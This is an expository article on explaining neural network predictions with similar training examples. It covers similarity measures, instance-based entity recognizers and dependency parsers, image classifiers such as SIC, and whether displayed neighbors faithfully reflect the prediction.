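# Nearest Training Examples as Explanations of Neural Network Predictions

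## Explaining a prediction by showing training examples

A neural network learns to classify from training examples that already carry the right label. One way to explain its prediction for a new input is to show the user the most similar training examples. Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations*, give a typical case from named entity recognition, which finds names in text and sorts them into types such as person, location and organization. Their system labeled "Tom Moody" as a person in a news sentence beginning "Tom Moody took six for 82". The five most similar training spans (runs of one or more words) were Ian Botham, Billy Mayfair, Mark Hutton, Steve Stricker and Darren Gough, all with the person label. Moody, Botham and Gough were cricketers, although the training labels contain no information about sport.

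Most readers who saw those five names would accept the label. The same system also labeled "Air France", in the phrase "spokesman for Air France", as a location. Its five neighbors were Colombia, Scotland, Nigeria, Gaza and Romania. Anyone who knows that Air France is an airline can see the mistake and guess that the word "France" caused it. In both cases the examples look like reasons for the label. A recurring question in research on this kind of explanation is whether such examples are good reasons, and what makes them bad ones. Much of the answer depends on what "similar" means inside a network.

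### Representations and similarity measures

A network turns each input into a vector of numbers, its representation, and computes the prediction from that. A representation usually has hundreds of numbers, but with only two of them it is a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The length of the arrow is the vector's norm, ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + …). Three measures of similarity between vectors a and b are in common use:

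- Euclidean distance: ‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)
- dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …
- cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Euclidean distance is the distance between the two vectors' endpoints, so a smaller value means greater similarity. The dot product grows when the vectors point in the same direction, and also when either vector gets longer. Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one, so it depends only on their directions.

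The choice among them can change the answer completely. Take an input with representation (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and three training examples:

| Training example | Vector | Norm | Euclidean distance to input | Dot product with input | Cosine similarity to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 10 | 5.0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.4 | 24 | 0.96 |
| C | (20, 0) | 20 | 17.5 | 60 | 0.60 |

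The nearest neighbor of an input is the training example most similar to it under a stated measure. Here that is B by Euclidean distance, A by cosine similarity and C by the dot product. C ranks first by the dot product only because its vector is long, since it lies far from the input and points in a quite different direction. Doubling C to (40, 0) would double its dot product to 120 but leave its cosine similarity at 0.60. An example with a very long vector can therefore rank first for many unrelated inputs. Researchers call such an example a hub.

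The three measures disagree in the table only because the vectors have different norms. If every vector has norm one, the squared distance ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) becomes 2 − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2cos(a, b), so all three measures put the training examples in the same order.

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes Euclidean distance as the typical choice for nearest-neighbor methods and cosine similarity as common in language processing, while the dot product comes from kernel models such as support vector machines. A designer also has to decide which vectors to compare, such as the raw inputs (the pixels of an image, say) or the last hidden layer, which is the network's representation one step before its output. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out that distances between raw inputs reflect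 the data but not the model, so most recent methods use the model in some way. *NObSP* (2026), for instance, computes a "contribution vector" for the class the network predicted and retrieves the training examples whose contribution vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. These examples are supposed to be cases in which the network formed its prediction in a similar way, which is a stronger claim than that the inputs look alike.

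Last, the system needs a set of training examples to compare with the input. *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) calls this the support set. It may be the whole training set or a sample of it. An example outside the support set can never appear as an explanation, however similar it is to the input.

### Similar examples and other kinds of explanation

An explanation by similar examples has the form "this is an X because similar cases were X". Hanawa and colleagues define this precisely using a relevance measure, a function that scores each training example against the input. The explanation is the training example with the highest score. The function uses the input's predicted label because the correct label is unknown.

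Such an explanation relies on the user to infer that cases with similar attributes are likely to have similar outcomes, as *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes. With several examples, the user can take an average that gives closer cases more weight. If two comparable houses sold for $300,000 and $400,000, and their similarities to a third house are 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted average for the third is $325,000. A prediction near that figure looks reasonable, while one of $600,000 warrants checking.

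The inference can go wrong even with a sensible measure. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that the user needs enough expertise to relate the neighbor to the new case, and that this relation must not be too complicated. Poché and colleagues add that people may misjudge which similarity mattered to the model. For example, if two objects are both red and round, a person may credit the color when the model relied on the shape. Where training data is sparse, even the nearest neighbor may be far from the new case, and a list of five examples looks the same to a user whether they are close or distant.

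Authors disagree about whether a similar example must have the same prediction as the input being explained. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, judges similarity by features alone, regardless of the model's prediction. Poché and colleagues regard a neighbor with a different prediction as a serious problem, because an example meant to support the model's decision then appears to contradict it. Requiring the same prediction better suits explanations of the form "because similar cases were X", since a neighbor labeled Y doesn't support X.

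Several other kinds of explanation use examples to answer different questions. A training example is influential if removing it and retraining the network would change the prediction. An example can closely resemble the input but have little influence, for instance when the network would have learned the same thing from a hundred near-copies. Work on language models often starts from estimates of influence, which rank far more documents than anyone can read. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, therefore study which 1 to 25 documents to show, and find that common ways of choosing them often do worse than picking at random.

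Prototypes are cases that represent a whole class or a recurring part of one. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that learns a set of prototypical parts during training and ties each to a patch of a training image. The network classifies a new image by how strongly its patches resemble these prototypes. The prototypes stay the same for every input, whereas a nearest-neighbor search runs separately for each input and can return any member of the support set, including an atypical one.

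A counterfactual example shows how the input would have to differ for the prediction to change. Many methods generate an artificial one, but *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses a real one: the training example closest to the input by Euclidean distance among those whose label differs from the prediction. For "Air France", which the entity recognizer labeled a location, that might be another airline labeled an organization. Such an example is realistic because it comes from the training data. However, according to earlier work cited by Poché and colleagues, good ones are hard to find because few datasets are dense enough to contain a close example with a different label.

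Highlighting marks the words or pixels of the input that mattered most to the prediction, without showing any other example. For Tom Moody, it might mark "took six for 82". The user learns which part of the sentence mattered but still has to work out why it should count toward "person". Highlights can also be combined with neighbors. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Kenny and Keane that computes a highlight map for every training example and then finds the examples whose maps are closest to the input's.

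### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that two qualities of a good explanation, plausibility and faithfulness, should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Some authors call plausibility "persuasiveness", and faithfulness has several other names, including "fidelity".

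Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a system that attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations written by people. Its output reads like a human reason because it was trained to, but nothing guarantees that it matches the classifier's computation. Searching for neighbors among raw inputs has the same problem. The examples it finds might look like excellent explanations, but it would return the same ones for two networks that worked in entirely different ways.

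The parser of Ouchi and colleagues is an example of the opposite case, faithfulness without plausibility. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In one version of their parser, the score of a possible link is the sum of its dot products with the links in the support set. The researchers looked up the nearest training link for a link inside the name "Jennifer M. Anderson" and for another inside the phrase "after all". Both searches returned the link that marks "find" as the main word of a sentence beginning "Please find". This link would convince nobody as a reason for either prediction, but it does contribute the largest single term to each score. Showing it is still only partly faithful, because each score is a sum over roughly 200,000 training links. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that explanations shouldn't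 be required to be fully faithful, since probably none can be.

Of the two mismatches, Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. The judge then makes a decision with legal consequences based on that belief, without the suspicion that an implausible explanation would have raised. They say this may be the worst case of all.

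Asking users cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so users' judgments measure plausibility. Better user performance on a task does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A system could do the same with neighbors, by showing plausible-looking examples beside correct predictions and strange ones beside errors.

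### Early history

Predicting from similar cases is much older than using such cases to explain predictions. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that copying the label of the nearest neighbor gives, with unlimited data, at most twice the lowest achievable error rate. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) built on the same idea with a family of methods that store training examples instead of rules or decision trees and assume that similar cases have similar classifications. It listed sensitivity to the choice of similarity function among the known weaknesses of nearest-neighbor methods. Language researchers took up the approach as memory-based language processing. In *Memory-Based Learning*, Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009) describe systems that keep every example because rare and atypical cases in language are often an essential part of the model. Such systems can,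 for example, work out the pronunciation of a letter from stored letters in similar surroundings. In all these systems the neighbors made the prediction, but in 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed using neighbors to explain a prediction made by another model. Keane and Kenny recount that the group's neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and that the explanation for a new patient was the earlier patient whose hidden-layer activations were closest in Euclidean distance. Around the same time, Shin and Park in South Korea combined neural networks with case retrieval, using the network to predict and the retrieved cases to explain. The paper by Caruana's group reported no trials with users, and when Keane and Kenny surveyed the field twenty years later, they found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested whether such cases help people understand a model.

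## Instance-based inference: computing predictions from training examples

Caruana's group used similar patients to explain a prediction that a network had made without them. In instance-based inference, the model computes the prediction from the input's similarity to training examples, so the examples it displays as an explanation also contribute to the prediction. The usual alternative, a weight-based model, learns a weight vector w for each label. It scores each label by the dot product w · h, where h is the input's representation, and predicts the label with the highest score. It doesn't need the training examples after training.

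Ouchi and colleagues built an instance-based entity recognizer in 2020 and an instance-based dependency parser in 2021. The recognizer applies an exponential function to each similarity and then adds up the results, while the parser adds up the similarities before applying the function. The order determines how much computation each model needs.

### The entity recognizer

The recognizer labels every possible span of a sentence. In "Franz Kafka is a novelist", the span "Franz Kafka" should get the person label, and "a novelist" should get the label NULL, which means it is not a name. Even this five-word sentence has 15 spans, and nearly all are NULL.

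An encoder network produces a representation h for each span. The model then gives every training span t a probability of being the neighbor of the input span s:

P(t | s) = exp(h_s · h_t) / Σ_u exp(h_s · h_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over all spans u in the support set. This operation is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The probability of a label y is the total for the training spans that carry it:

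P(y | s) = Σ P(t | s), over all training spans t with label y

Suppose the support set holds one person's name with similarity 4 to the input and two place names with similarity 3 each. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 20.1, so the neighbor probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The two place names together give location a probability of 0.42, so the predicted label is person. Each extra unit of similarity multiplies a span's weight by about 2.7, so one close neighbor can outweigh several slightly more distant ones.

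Training adjusts the encoder to raise the probability of the correct label. That probability rises when a span becomes more similar to spans with its own label than to spans with other labels, so training makes spans with the same label more similar to each other. The technique adapts neighborhood components analysis, a method from the mid-2000s for learning a similarity measure that suits nearest-neighbor classification.

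Comparing each input with the entire training set would be slow, so Ouchi and colleagues used 50 training sentences at a time. During training they drew these at random. At test time the recognizer picks the 50 training sentences most similar to the input sentence, using the cosine similarity between sentence vectors, each of which is the average of the sentence's word vectors. Only spans from these 50 sentences can affect the prediction, and the recognizer compares them with spans in the input using the dot product.

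The researchers compared the recognizer with a weight-based model that had the same encoder. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. They tested on news text with flat names and on biomedical text with nested names, where one name can contain another. They tried word vectors from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, and from BERT, a pretrained language model whose vectors depend on context.

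| Test | Word vectors | Weight-based F1 | Instance-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat names | GloVe | 90.68 | 90.73 |
| Nested names | GloVe | 73.76 | 74.20 |
| Flat names | BERT | 90.48 | 90.48 |
| Nested names | BERT | 73.27 | 73.92 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. The scores for flat names are practically equal, since single runs of the weight-based model varied by more than the difference. The gains on nested names are small. The two models also lost accuracy at about the same rate when the researchers cut the training data to a half, a quarter and an eighth. So in these tests, predicting from examples did not reduce accuracy.

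The instance-based and weight-based models differed in which examples were close to each other. The instance-based model's five nearest neighbors for "Tom Moody" were all names of people. The weight-based model's first neighbor was also a person, Billy Mayfair, but the other four were NULL spans such as "Billy" and "Billy Mayfair and Paul Goydos". A weight-based model can classify well if its weight vectors separate the labels, even when the closest spans have different labels, so its neighbors are less useful as reasons for a label.

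### Using neighbors to find the cause of an error

This design can help developers understand errors. Ouchi and colleagues found that the recognizer tended to mislabel spans that contain the name of a place or an organization, such as "Air France". For that span, a weight-based model would give a developer only a high score for "location". The instance-based recognizer also retrieves the place names that contributed most to the wrong label, which show that the encoder had placed the airline among countries.

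The neighbors don't show why the model placed "Air France" near them. The word "France" is the most obvious explanation, but the context could also be responsible, because "spokesman for" can precede a country as easily as a company. A developer could test this by replacing "Air France" with "Lufthansa" in the same sentence. If the label changed to organization, the name would be the cause, and adding airlines with country names to the training data might help. If the label stayed the same, the context would be the more likely cause.

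### The dependency parser

In "She wrote long novels", a dependency parser should link "She" to "wrote" as its subject, "novels" to "wrote" as its object, and "long" to "novels" as a modifier. Each link, called a dependency edge, connects a head, such as "wrote", to a dependent, such as "novels". Every word has exactly one head, and the head of the main word, "wrote", is an artificial word named ROOT. The parser of Ouchi and colleagues first finds the head of each word and then labels the link as subject, object and so on.

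The training examples in this model are links, so the parser needs one vector for a pair of words. Its encoder gives every word two vectors, one for its role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. The representation of a link is

h = W(h_head ⊙ h_dep)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number and W is a learned matrix. The multiplication turned out to be essential. When the researchers added the two vectors, or simply joined them end to end, accuracy at finding heads fell to about 20%. The algebra suggests a reason, at least for the dot product. With addition, the score of a link splits into one part that depends only on the head and another that depends only on the dependent. When the parser compares possible heads for a given word, the dependent's part is always the same and can't affect the choice. The same head would then win for every word in the sentence.

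To score a possible link, the parser adds up its similarities to all the links in the support set:

score(h) = Σ_e sim(h, h_e), over all training links e

The function sim is either the dot product or cosine similarity multiplied by a constant, which the researchers set to 64. A softmax over the possible heads of a word turns the scores into probabilities, and the parser picks the most probable head. The support set contains only correct links, so a high score means the candidate resembles correct links in general. For English web text, the set holds 204,585 links from about 12,500 sentences.

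Labeling works the same way, except that each label has its own support set. The score for "object" is the sum of the link's similarities to all training links labeled "object", and the score for "subject" uses only links labeled "subject". The model predicts the label with the highest score. The scores are sums, not averages, so a common label's score adds up many more terms than a rare label's.

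### Explainable mode and fast mode

In explainable mode, the parser computes every similarity separately and can show the user the training links with the highest similarity. This takes a lot of computation. A sentence of 20 words has 400 possible links, counting ROOT as a possible head, and comparing each with 204,585 training links takes about 82 million similarity computations.

Fast mode gives exactly the same predictions with far less work. With N training links and the dot product as the similarity, the score is

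h · h₁ + h · h₂ + … + h · h_N = h · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) = h · H

where H is the sum of all the training vectors. For example, take three training links with vectors (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 1), whose sum H is (3, 3). A candidate with vector (2, 1) has dot products of 4, 6 and −1 with them, which add up to 9. Its dot product with H is 6 + 3 = 9 as well.

The parser can compute H once, before parsing new text. Finding the heads in the 20-word sentence then takes 400 dot products instead of 82 million. The same shortcut works with cosine similarity if the parser scales every training vector to length one before summing them, and scales the candidate too. Labeling needs one summed vector per label. Ouchi and colleagues suggest parsing in fast mode and switching to explainable mode when a result looks suspicious.

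The shortcut works because the dot product distributes over addition. The entity recognizer applies the exponential function, which doesn't distribute over addition, to each similarity before adding. Its score for a label is therefore proportional to exp(h · h₁) + exp(h · h₂) + …, which can't be computed from the sum of the vectors. For example, a support set containing (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same sum, (0, 0), as one containing (0, 0) twice. For an input (2, 0), adding the dot products gives 0 for both sets, but adding their exponentials gives about 7.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The recognizer therefore has to compare each input span with every span in its 50 sentences.

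The order of operations can also change the prediction. In the earlier example, one person's name had similarity 4 and two place names each had similarity 3. The recognizer's method gives "person" 0.58 and "location" 0.42, while adding the similarities first gives "person" 4 and "location" 6. Adding first gives more influence to a large number of moderately similar examples.

The fast-mode score h · H has the same form as the weight-based score h · w, with H in place of the learned vector w, so it is doubtful that any single training link can explain the result. The parser may also need very few examples. Multiplying H by a positive number doesn't change which head scores highest, so a small sample is enough if its sum points in roughly the same direction as H. Ouchi and colleagues tested the parser on four kinds of English text that it had not trained on, using the links from one randomly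 drawn training sentence as the support set. It found the correct head for 83.7% of words on average, compared with 83.8% with all the training sentences.

### Accuracy of the parser

*Multi-Task Learning by using Contextualized Word Representations for Syntactic Parsing* (2026) defines the two standard scores in parsing research. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the correct head, and the labeled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage with both the correct head and the correct label. Ouchi and colleagues trained parsers using either learned weights or similarities to training links, then made predictions using either method. They tested each combination of training and prediction methods on English news text and on 13 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with hand-checked parses.

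| Trained with | Predicts with | Measure | English news UAS / LAS | 13-language average UAS / LAS | Russian UAS / LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights | Dot product | 96.4 / 95.3 | 89.0 / 85.6 | 94.2 / 92.7 |
| Weights | Weights | Cosine | 96.4 / 95.3 | 89.0 / 85.6 | 94.1 / 92.7 |
| Weights | Training links | Dot product | 96.4 / 94.4 | 89.0 / 85.2 | 94.2 / 92.4 |
| Weights | Training links | Cosine | 93.0 / 91.8 | 83.0 / 79.5 | 57.7 / 56.5 |
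| Training links | Training links | Dot product | 96.4 / 95.3 | 89.3 / 85.7 | 94.3 / 92.8 |
| Training links | Training links | Cosine | 96.4 / 95.3 | 89.0 / 85.5 | 94.1 / 92.6 |

Five of the six combinations find about 89% of heads across the 13 languages. With the dot product, the researchers could discard the weights after training and use the training links instead, which left the average UAS at 89.0 and lowered the LAS by 0.4 points.

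The exception is the parser that trained with weights and predicted from training links by cosine similarity. Its average UAS was 83.0, and on Russian it found only 57.7% of heads. Even without Russian, its average is about 3.5 points below that of the weight-based cosine parser. The researchers do not explain the Russian result. Lack of data is an unlikely cause, because Russian had the largest training set of the 13 languages, with 48,800 sentences. A more likely cause is that training with weights does not require the training links, once scaled to length one, to add up to a vector that picks out correct heads. Training with similarities does require this, and cosine similarity reaches 89.0 when the parser is trained that way.

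Other researchers have also had mixed results from adding neighbors to a network trained without them. *GraphNNK* (2026) classifies graphs this way. At one point in training, switching to neighbors raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7%, but at the end of training the neighbors generally did worse than the network's own classifier.

When the parser trains with similarities, the dot product and cosine similarity are about equally accurate, but they retrieve very different links. Cosine similarity much more often finds a link with the same grammatical label as the input, while the dot product returns the same few links for most inputs.

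These 2021 scores come from a parser whose encoder combined BERT with a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. Much of the later work on parsing has tried other architectures. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) compares a recurrent parser with parsers built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The transformers did better on French, Romanian and Afrikaans, and the recurrent parser did better on Xhosa and Wolof. Other work uses language models themselves as parsers. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025), the model writes out each word's part of speech, then its head, then the label.

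*POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) retrieves parsed training sentences by their part-of-speech patterns and gives them to a language model as demonstrations. The examples affect the output, but the model combines them inside the network rather than through a sum of similarities that would show each one's contribution.

### Image classifiers

Similar designs in computer vision are based on the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964, which predicts a value as a weighted average of known values, with more weight on nearby cases. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) applied it to representations from a neural network. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, studied it as a replacement for the last layer of an image classifier. Like the entity recognizer, their model applies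 a softmax to similarities and sums the results for each label, but it measures similarity by Euclidean distance. Its error rate was lower than that of a weight-based model on the same network for aircraft types (39.9% against 49.4%) but slightly higher for dog breeds (38.1% against 37.4%).

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, object to the softmax in this design. Its weights always add up to one, so the explanation will present some training image as similar even if the input resembles none. If there are only two training images, at distances 1 and 2 from the input, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At distances 101 and 102, they get the same weights. A user who sees only the weights can't tell a close match from a very distant one. The fixed total is also a problem for photographs with several correct labels, since a person, a chair and a table can't all have a probability above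 one half.

Like the parser, SIC (similarity-based interpretable classification) adds up similarities without a softmax. The score of a class is the sum of the input's similarities to three training images of that class, divided by a constant, plus another constant. Each class gets its own probability, so several classes can have high probabilities at once, or none can. During training, the system repeatedly sorts each class's training images into three clusters and keeps the image closest to the center of each cluster as a support image. For 120 dog breeds, this gives 360 support images, few enough for a person to look through before using the model.

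SIC differs from the models of Ouchi and colleagues mainly in its small support set. Their parser can search 200,000 links for the one most like a particular input, while SIC compares every input with the same three images per class. This makes SIC similar to a prototype network, although its prototypes are whole training images. With so few images, it might miss an unusual training image that would have been the best match.

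SIC also measures similarity differently. For an input vector f and a support vector v, in the version that Wolf and colleagues tested, the similarity is

sim(f, v) = ‖f‖ · cos(f, v)²

The score depends on the length of the input's vector but not on that of the support vector, so a support image can't rank first just because its vector is long, as example C did in the comparison of the three measures. Squaring the cosine reduces the effect of weak matches, since a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Because of the squaring, the three support vectors of a class can't be added together into one, but three comparisons per class take little compute anyway.

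SIC can also show which pixels produced a match. For any one input, its network's layers together amount to multiplying the pixels by a single matrix, so the class score can be divided among the pixels. This helps because people who see only the neighbors may attribute a match to the wrong similarity. The model only barely predicted "cat" for one photograph with a cat. Maps of the support images showed that it relied heavily on the cats' eyes, and only one eye was visible in the photograph. For the class "TV/monitor", the map of one support image highlighted a keyboard as well as the screen, which suggests that the model had learned to associate the two.

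The maps also helped the researchers debug a model for detecting cloudy areas in chest X-rays. One support image seemed suspicious because its map covered most of the picture instead of a particular region. They found that the image's vector was very close to that of a support image from the opposite class, and concluded that the model had not yet learned to separate the two classes well.

SIC's accuracy relative to a standard network of the same type depends on the task. On photographs of everyday objects, SIC reached 97.0% and the standard network 96.7%. On the X-rays, SIC reached 79.1%, 0.65 points below the standard network. The gap was larger on dog breeds, where SIC reached 83.5% and the standard network 87.2%. Wolf and colleagues also trained Wang and Sabuncu's softmax model on the two tasks where each image has only one label. It was more accurate than SIC on both, by 1.7 points for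 dogs and 0.2 points for X-rays.

### How many examples make the prediction

In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) avoid forced neighbors in another way. Their model learns a radius for each training example, and an example contributes substantially only if the input falls within its radius. An input far from every training example would activate almost none of them. On small color photographs, the model was about as accurate as a simple weight-based network (68.8% against 68.9%) when the researchers trained all its parts together. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when they instead used a fixed image encoder that had been trained with a weight-based classifier.

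Their results include predictions that differ from the labels of the top examples. The model correctly rated the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" as positive. The example that contributed most was "I loved this film", labeled very positive, and the next was labeled negative, so neither had the predicted label. The prediction came from adding up many contributions, and a user who saw only these two examples would have trouble working out why it was "positive".

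Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measured how widely such contributions spread. They took a large pretrained model for data tables and replaced its last step with a weighted average of training labels. Across 55 datasets, average accuracy was 82.9%, practically the same as for a comparable model with an ordinary neural network as its last step. To count the examples behind a prediction, they used the perplexity of the weights:

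exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

If five examples each have a weight of one fifth, the perplexity is 5. If one of them dominates, the perplexity is closer to 1. In the version that weighted every training row by its distance, the average perplexity was 28.6% of the number of training rows. For a table with 10,000 training rows, that equals about 2,860 equally weighted examples. Every weight can be inspected, but there are too many examples for a person to read through.

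Letting only the five nearest rows vote shortened the list so that the user can see every example that contributed to the prediction, but it lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 81.3%. On a diabetes dataset, five neighbors found through the pretrained model's representations predicted the diagnosis correctly for 75.3% of patients, compared with 68.8% for five neighbors found from the raw measurements. The neighbors found through the representations were especially similar to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors for the disease.

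## Faithfulness: whether the examples shown decided the prediction

A model that takes a vote among five rows can show all five, but most instance-based models compare the input with far more examples than they display. For these models, whether the displayed examples explain the prediction depends on how the model combines the similarities.

### The argument for faithfulness by design

The model builds its score from similarities to training examples and shows the examples with the largest similarities, so the argument is that those examples are why it answered as it did. Ouchi and colleagues reason this way about their parser. They say that because it uses the training links explicitly, a user can easily grasp what each link contributes, and that the links with large contributions explain why it made the prediction.

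The argument is part of a wider case, associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for building models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, the weights a network gives to the words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes attention as one of many such ideas that later failed. *Birds look like cars* (2025), which studies attacks on prototype networks, argues that it is hard to call any deep architecture interpretable by design, although a particular trained network may look interpretable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a transparent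 design does not guarantee faithful reasoning, but helps people find a spurious step and see what produced it.

In instance-based models, the examples shown do decide the prediction, but only at the end of the computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that the nearest training samples fully determine an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier's prediction, with no approximation. In a neural version, an encoder first turns the input into a vector, and the neighbors do not explain how it does this. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) describes a similar limit in networks that classify graphs using prototypes. Their explanations are faithful to the prototypes by construction, but that guarantee no longer holds once the prototypes are translated back into parts of the input graph.

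The second step holds if the system ranks examples by the same similarity that it uses for scoring. The parser does this. The entity recognizer does it only within the 50 sentences it has already selected by another measure, so a closer span elsewhere in the training set would not affect the score or be shown.

The third step is the weakest, because the largest contribution to a score need not decide the outcome. Many smaller contributions can outweigh it.

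### When the nearest neighbor has the losing label

Suppose a parser has to label a link as obj (object) or det (determiner, the link between a noun and a word such as "the"). The query's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The support set has two obj examples, both (1, 0), and one det example, (0, 1). All these vectors have length one, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities. The query's similarity is 0.6 to each obj example and 0.8 to the det example, so the det example is the nearest neighbor.

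The similarities sum to 1.2 for obj and 0.8 for det, so the model predicts obj. But a system that displays the nearest neighbor shows a det link.

The alternative is to apply a softmax to the individual similarities before adding them up, as the entity recognizer does. The result then depends on the scale, a number that multiplies every similarity before the exponential is taken. At scale 1, the two obj examples contribute 2 × exp(0.6) = 3.64 and the det example contributes exp(0.8) = 2.23, so the prediction is still obj. At scale 64, the det example's exponential is about 362,000 times that of a single obj example, so the prediction becomes det.

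| How the model combines the similarities | obj | det | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the nearest neighbor | – | – | det |
| Majority vote of all three examples | 2 | 1 | obj |
| Sum of similarities | 1.2 | 0.8 | obj |
| Softmax before summing, scale 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | obj |
| Softmax before summing, scale 64 | 0.000006 | 0.999994 | det |

The prediction changes from obj to det at a scale of about 3.5, where exp(0.2 × scale) reaches 2 and the det example's lead makes up for being outnumbered. In general, if the nearest neighbor's cosine similarity is at least g higher than that of each of the n examples with other labels, its label must win once the scale exceeds ln(n)/g. With 200,000 competing examples and a scale of 64, this guarantee requires a lead of 0.19. With a smaller lead, the nearest neighbor's label may still win.

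The parser's cosine version also has a scale of 64, but because it adds first, its scores in this example are 76.8 for obj and 51.2 for det. The parser would give obj a probability of almost 1, even though the nearest neighbor would still be labeled det.

Copying the nearest neighbor's label is the only method that always ties the prediction to that neighbor. Applying a softmax before summing does so when the scale is high enough, given the nearest neighbor's lead in similarity over the others. Adding similarities without a softmax doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a majority vote among several neighbors. The entity recognizer is an intermediate case because it has no fixed scale but uses the dot product, so longer vectors have the same effect as a higher scale.

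The winning head's nearest training link may also fail to explain why the parser chose that head over another, because the same training links contribute to the score of every candidate. Suppose one training link has a similarity of 0.9 to both the winning candidate and the runner-up, while another has similarities of 0.5 and −0.1. The first is the winner's nearest neighbor, but it adds the same amount to both scores and so has no effect on the choice between them. The second puts the winner 0.6 ahead. To explain the choice, a system would have to rank training links by the difference between their similarities to the two candidates.

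### Replacing the training set with one random sentence

The parser's fast mode gives the same predictions from a single summed vector, which is further reason to doubt the third step. Another is that the parser finds heads almost as well with one randomly drawn support sentence as with the whole training set (a UAS of 83.7 against 83.8).

The average was also 83.8 with ten or a hundred support sentences, and using a single sentence lowered the score by no more than 0.1 points in any of the four kinds of test text. These scores come from the cosine version of the parser, but Ouchi and colleagues saw the same tendency in the other versions that predict from training links. They had expected accuracy to drop, and suggest it didn't because training had placed correct links close together and far from incorrect ones. If so, almost any correct links would lead the parser toward the right head.

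If an arbitrary sentence works as well as the whole training set, a query's close resemblance to its nearest training link is unlikely to have led the parser to the right head. The encoder may have learned a general direction for "correct link", which any few training links can indicate. This is an inference from the two results, not a claim by Ouchi and colleagues, who present the summed vector as a way to save time.

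The best reply is that the summed vector consists only of training links, and computing the total in one operation does not change what went into it. The displayed link can still have contributed even if many other links would have supported the same answer, just as votes together decide an election won by thousands even though no single vote changes the result.

The experiment also does not rule out this reply, because it compared accuracy, not individual predictions. Parsers with scores of 83.7 and 83.8 could in principle choose different heads for up to 32.5% of words, if they made their errors on different words. The experiment also tested only the choice of heads. With a single sentence, many labels would have empty support sets.

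The reply supports the claim that the training links jointly produce the score and that each link's share is known exactly. It doesn't show that the displayed link is the reason for the answer, because that link's share can be tiny. Cosine similarity before scaling is at most 1. If the average similarity to the 204,585 links of the English web training set were 0.1, the total would be about 20,500, and the top link could contribute at most 0.005% of it.

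A one-sentence support set would make each link's share much larger. An average sentence in that training set has about 16 links, so the parser could display every link behind a prediction. The explanation would be more faithful, but probably less plausible, because the links would come from a random sentence and might look nothing like the query.

### Completeness and wrapper boxes

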